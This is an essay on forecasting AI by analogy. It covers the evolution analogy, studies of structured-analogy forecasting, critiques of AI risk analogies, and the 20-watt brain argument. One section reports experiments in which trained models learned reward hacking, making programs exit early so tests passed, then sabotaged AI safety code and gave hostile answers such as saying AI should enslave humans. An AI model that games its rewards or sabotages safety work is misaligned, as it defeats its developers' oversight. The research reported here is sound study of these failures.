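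In a hypothetical population of 1,000 animals, 100 carry the gene. The gene harms every animal, so those without it leave an average of 0.90 offspring each, while carriers leave 0.92. The next generation has 810 animals without the gene and 92 with it. The species has shrunk by almost 10%, but the gene's share has risen from 10% to 10.2%, and it can keep rising until the species dies out.

By this standard, people who could afford six children and choose to have one are not doing what their genes were selected for. Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and whole species, and that his argument depended only on humans not having failed. Another commenter noted that families who want many children will gradually replace those who don't. But that takes many generations, and an AI system could do a lot of damage before any comparable process corrected it.

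The absence of ruins from earlier technological species is weak evidence about whether intelligent species tend to survive. We know of only one species that has developed advanced technology, so there would be no ruins whether intelligent species usually survived or usually died out. It is also early to judge whether humans will last, since more than half of countries now have too few births to keep their populations steady without immigration.

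Developers want an AI to behave in certain ways for certain reasons, so the relevant fact about evolution is that human motives differ from the result that selection favoured. This matters more than the dispute over how to measure evolution's success. The large human population would be an encouraging precedent if developers instead wanted as many copies of an AI as possible. Cannell's argument does count against the strong claim that such a mismatch between motives and result must quickly eliminate the result.

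### Experiments on trained models

Researchers can now test directly whether training produces behaviour that nobody rewarded. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a test in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where they knew cheating was possible. One trick was to make a program exit early so that the scoring system recorded a pass.

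The model learned to cheat, as expected, since cheating earned reward. But at about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that had earned no reward. When the researchers asked it to work on code for an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Further training on ordinary conversations made its conversational answers look fine, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks.

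They then repeated the training, this time telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

Jan Betley and colleagues had found something similar in February 2025, without using rewards. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

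Both experiments support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers can get goals or behaviour they didn't train for, but neither fits the sweetener example very well. Evolved drives no longer reliably lead to reproduction because people found new ways to satisfy them. These models seem to have learned what kind of character cheats or writes sabotaged code, and then behaved like that character elsewhere. That would explain why one instruction could change the result so much. This mechanism depends on the models having learned from human writing, as Karpathy stressed, and nobody would have predicted it from evolutionary history.

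The experiments also have limits. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the model about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it, so the 12% doesn't estimate how often ordinary training goes wrong. Betley and colleagues picked questions that brought out the effect. A more capable model might also hide such behaviour better, or understand more clearly what its developers want.

Even so, the comparison with evolution should change a forecast much less once results like these are available. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that training often produces harmful unintended behaviour, and gives the evolutionary precedent a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The precedent alone raises her probability to 60%. If she first learns of experiments with a ratio of 10, her probability is already 91%, and the precedent raises it only to 94%. The ratios are invented, and she might reasonably choose a lower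 one for experiments this artificial. But better experiments on newer models can improve that part of her estimate, whereas human evolution happened only once.

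## Deciding how much weight the comparison deserves

A forecaster who gives a precedent a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is guessing. It would help to know how often forecasts by analogy are right. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI, but a few researchers have for strikes, takeovers, government schemes and a space mission.

### Experiments on forecasting by analogy

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts would end, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile bid for a telephone company and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. An earlier draft, Green and Armstrong's *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), reports that they disguised the conflicts, which were already over, offered three to six possible outcomes for each, and found the experts through the email lists of specialists in conflict and forecasting.

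Some experts picked an outcome. Others described as many similar conflicts as they could, listed the similarities and differences, rated each conflict's similarity from 0 to 10 and said which outcome it matched. The researchers then applied a fixed rule, taking the outcome of the conflict the expert had rated most similar.

| Forecasts | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
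| Experts without the method | 32% |
| Experts with the method | 46% |
| With the method, one analogy | 38% |
| With the method, two or more analogies | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The gain from several analogies is hard to interpret because Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the methods at random. Experts who could think of several similar conflicts may just have known more about that kind of conflict. If so, asking someone with one analogy to think of another might not help. The 60% figure also comes from only 23 forecasts.

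One result avoids this problem because it compares experts' predictions with those a fixed rule produced from their own analogies. In 22 cases, an expert listed analogies and then made a prediction that contradicted them. These predictions were right 25% of the time, while the rule, applied to the same experts' analogies, was right 45% of the time. Experts' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that in a related study of experts who did not use the method, high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and low-confidence ones 41%.

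Later tests have been less encouraging. In *Forecasting effectiveness of policy implementation strategies*, Savio and Nikolopoulos (2009) gave a simpler version of the method to people with moderate expertise and found no statistical evidence that it beat unaided judgment. Their samples were small, so they could have missed a real benefit.

Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked experts for forecasts about two schemes in an EU country, one that subsidised students' laptops and one that taught parents about internet safety. Analogies reduced the average percentage error by 8.4%, but they made the forecasts worse on two of the five questions. Without the question about how many weeks it would take half the students to join, the experts who used analogies did about 11% worse than those who didn't. Five experts who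 pooled their analogies over dinner cut the error by 54%, but they were a single group and all highly experienced.

*Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, by Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, reports the test closest to technology. Business students read a disguised description of a mission to another planet and predicted what share of its scientific objectives it would achieve, choosing from five ranges. The share who chose correctly was 22.6% unaided and 27.3% with analogies. Those percentages fit 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the share may have risen only because some students who had been wrong missed the second session. The students who used analogies had also already answered the same question once.

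Even the good results apply only partly to AI. Two strikes have a shared cause, since in both people bargain over money and lose income while they wait. Green and Armstrong's experts could also draw on many finished disputes, including some they had been involved in. Nobody has direct experience of transformative AI arriving, and a forecaster who wants a date or an amount of computing power can't choose it from a list of four options. The 46% is therefore almost no evidence of how accurate a comparison between brains and computers will be. The procedure is still worth using, especially writing down several cases and their differences before making a forecast.

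### Choosing cases before seeing what they show

Green and Armstrong suspect that, without a procedure, people find one analogy that supports their forecast and stop looking. Their example is an oil refinery that the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency approved in Maine. The officials relied on an analogy to the port of Milford Haven in Wales, which hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

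The psychologist Daniel Kahneman found a whole set of cases more useful. He was on a team designing a school course in Israel, and its members expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. The colleague had known about the other teams when he made his own estimate, but he hadn't used that knowledge.

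An AI forecaster can copy this by writing a rule for which cases to include before looking up any results. For example, she could include every ability of animals that engineers spent at least twenty years trying to match, whether or not they succeeded. She should also decide in advance what to measure and what date to count from. If there are too many cases to research, she can pick some at random. A colleague who doesn't know what she hopes to find could apply the rule.

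She then has to ask how many independent cases she has. Cars, aeroplanes and motorboats all overtook animals within a few decades, but largely for one reason, which was that engineers had learned to build light engines that burn oil. If $n$ cases are equally informative and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is about as informative as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

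independent cases. Five cases with a correlation of 0.8 are worth $5/4.2$, or about 1.2. If each one alone would justify a likelihood ratio of 3, treating them as independent gives $3^5 = 243$. Using the effective number gives roughly $3^{1.2}$, or 3.7. Adding more vehicles hardly helps, because with that correlation even a thousand would be worth only 1.25 cases.

Writers on AI overuse flight partly because it is a convenient example. Almost everyone has seen a bird and an aeroplane, the first success has an exact date, and the Wright brothers left good records. People also remember flight because it worked. If the rule for choosing cases included failures, it would add projects that hardly anyone cites, such as attempts to build machines that copy themselves. Writers on AI have used flight since at least 1960, but repeating the example doesn't make it stronger evidence, because it is still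 only one case.

### Barnett's case against analogies

In January 2024 Matthew Barnett, the forecaster who had checked Platt's Law, published *Against Most, but Not All, AI Risk Analogies*. He accepted that analogies can help explain an idea to someone new to it. He objected that people offer them as arguments, which gives the false impression that a specific, credible model of AI lies behind them. He wanted people to argue from what they know about AI itself.

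Comparing AI with an alien species makes it sound foreign and dangerous, but an alien, unlike AI, wouldn't have learned from human writing. Someone who wanted to reassure people could compare AI with a dog, which humans bred to be helpful. Unless there is reason to think that AI's motives develop as an alien's or a dog's do, the choice between them mostly reflects what the speaker already believed.

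An analogy can show that an assumption doesn't always hold, even when the analogy predicts nothing. Suppose someone claims that anything that learns from decent people must end up sharing their values. Some children of kind parents grow up to be cruel, so the claim is false as a general rule. We can't infer from this how often AI systems will turn out badly, but the person who made the claim now needs to explain why AI would be an exception.

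A counterexample is valid even if someone searched hard for it, because a single exception refutes a claim about what must happen. The exception has to be real, so aliens don't count, since nobody has met one. The reply also doesn't answer most of Barnett's criticism, because people usually use these analogies to argue that something is likely.

### Weak arguments that are the best available

Forecasters often have nothing better than a weak comparison. In December 2025, Rohin Shah and a critic discussed how to handle this situation in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. Shah had said that biological anchors were a bad way to forecast AI timelines, but better than the others people had tried. He admitted that the argument was "kind of" crazy in an absolute sense. The critic asked whether investing a lot in it would therefore be a mistake.

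Shah agreed that it would usually be a mistake to adopt the model's probabilities directly, to stop looking for other arguments, or to do something that would be very harmful if the model were slightly wrong. But he thought a large change of belief could be reasonable. If someone starts with only vague opinions, even an error-prone argument can change them a lot, as long as it has some connection with reality.

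The critic gave two reasons why the comparison should barely change a forecast. The first is that whatever year advanced AI arrives, people will have produced plenty of crazy arguments for other years, so a crazy argument for 2050 is hardly evidence for 2050. The second, which the critic preferred, is that people start out without having thought of most of the relevant hypotheses. Spelling out a crazy model adds detail to one hypothesis that is probably false, which may stimulate better ideas but shouldn't change the overall forecast much.

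An invented calculation shows what they disagreed about. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within a certain decade, and a new model puts the chance at 60%. If she thinks the model has a 5% chance of being a sound guide, and keeps her old estimate otherwise, her new probability is

$$0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.22.$$

If she gives the model a 40% chance of being sound, the result is 36%. The critic is right about the first case and Shah is right about the second. The lack of a better model doesn't justify raising the chance that this one is sound from 5% to 40%.

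Shah largely accepted this. He said that if biological anchors were merely the clearest model available, a large update would usually be a mistake. But he gave them a "medium" probability of being a good general framework, and thought they were more informative than anyone's intuition about how close AI was. His main reason was that this style of reasoning had roughly worked in a few cases where people knew the answer. His argument therefore depends heavily on how those cases were chosen. He still wanted the constant-gap claim tested much more thoroughly.

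Yudkowsky answered in the same discussion that forecasters do better to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things. This is good advice about what to publish, but someone deciding how to spend money still acts on some probability. Karnofsky said in that discussion that a 10–50% chance of advanced AI by 2036 had been enough to justify urgent action. When a decision would be the same anywhere in such a range, the weight given to a weak comparison matters less.

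### The 20-watt argument from start to finish

A common argument is that the brain runs on about 20 watts, so AI will soon run on far less power. It is short enough to work through step by step.

The source is a human brain and the target is an AI system. Both process information and obey the same physics, but they differ in materials, speed and how they learn. The sentence contains two conclusions, one about possibility (a machine could do a person's intellectual work on 20 watts) and one about a date. "Soon" and "far less" need definitions, so we will take the second conclusion to be that a 20-watt machine will do a competent programmer's job by the end of 2030.

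Intelligent work doesn't require low power use, since AI systems already do useful work in data centres that use far more than the brain's 20 watts. This supports the view that capable AI is possible, but it weakens the argument about power, because developers can sell their systems without ever getting power use that low.

Watts are also an incomplete measure because they leave out how quickly the machine finishes the job. A limit of 20 watts makes sense for a robot or a laptop, but less sense for a data centre.

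The task matters at least as much. Small language models already run on phones, which draw well under 20 watts, and can summarise an email, so the forecast has come true for that task. A programmer's job includes finding out what people want, working in a large body of existing code and fixing mistakes over several weeks, so a test on short exercises wouldn't show whether the forecast had come true for programming.

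The brain's low power use has two main explanations. One is that food was scarce as it evolved, a pressure that AI companies face only weakly, through their electricity bills. The other is that a synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it, while an ordinary chip spends much of its energy moving weights between memory and processor. Engineers can try to copy the synapse's arrangement, and some are building chips that compute inside their memory.

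Physics leaves plenty of room for improvement in energy efficiency, and the argument for this doesn't rely on evidence from brains. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. A 20-watt machine doing $10^{15}$ operations per second could use $2 \times 10^{-14}$ joules for each, nearly seven million times that minimum. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the machine would be well within the limit.

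To estimate a date, the forecaster needs to know how large the gap is and how fast it is closing. H100 chips, including their servers and cooling, would need about 3,500 watts to do $10^{15}$ operations per second. The table also covers the low and high ends of Carlsmith's range for the brain. It assumes that operations per joule double every two years. The last column also assumes that, every eight months, better software halves the number of operations a job needs.

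| Brain's operations per second | Power needed with H100s | Years to reach 20 W, hardware alone | Years with better software too |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | 35 W | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| $10^{15}$ | 3,500 W | 15 | 3.7 |
| $10^{17}$ | 350,000 W | 28 | 7 |

The answers run from five months to 28 years. The software rate is Ho and colleagues' central estimate for training language models, and it may not apply to running them. Newer chips than the H100 would shorten the wait. More importantly, the table assumes that a program already exists that can do the job with as many operations as a brain uses, and the brain's 20 watts provide no information about when one will exist. Developers may also use the savings for larger models, as they often have.

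The brain's evolutionary history doesn't narrow the range, because evolutionary time is no guide to engineering time.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Someone who has never considered the matter might give even odds that any machine could do a person's intellectual work on 20 watts. She might think evolution had a 50% chance of producing a 20-watt brain if such a machine is possible, but only a 1% chance if it is not, because brains would then have to rely on something that no machine could ever have. The likelihood ratio is 50, so the existence of 20-watt brains raises her probability from 50% to 98%.

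Suppose the forecaster starts with a 10% probability that engineers will succeed soon. Human brains would run on 20 watts whether engineers succeeded by 2030 or by 2060, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. A generous ratio of 1.1, which allows for the small chance that the goal was impossible, raises her probability to about 11%. If she had already taken the brain into account when she chose 10%, her probability should stay at 10%.

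Evidence about machines could change her probability much more. Suppose that in 2028 somebody demonstrates a 100-watt computer that completes week-long programming projects without help. If she thinks this is eight times as likely to happen if the forecast is true as if it is false, her probability rises from 11% to about 50%. Until something like that happens, she should accept that a 20-watt machine is possible but give the argument almost no weight as a reason to expect one by 2030.
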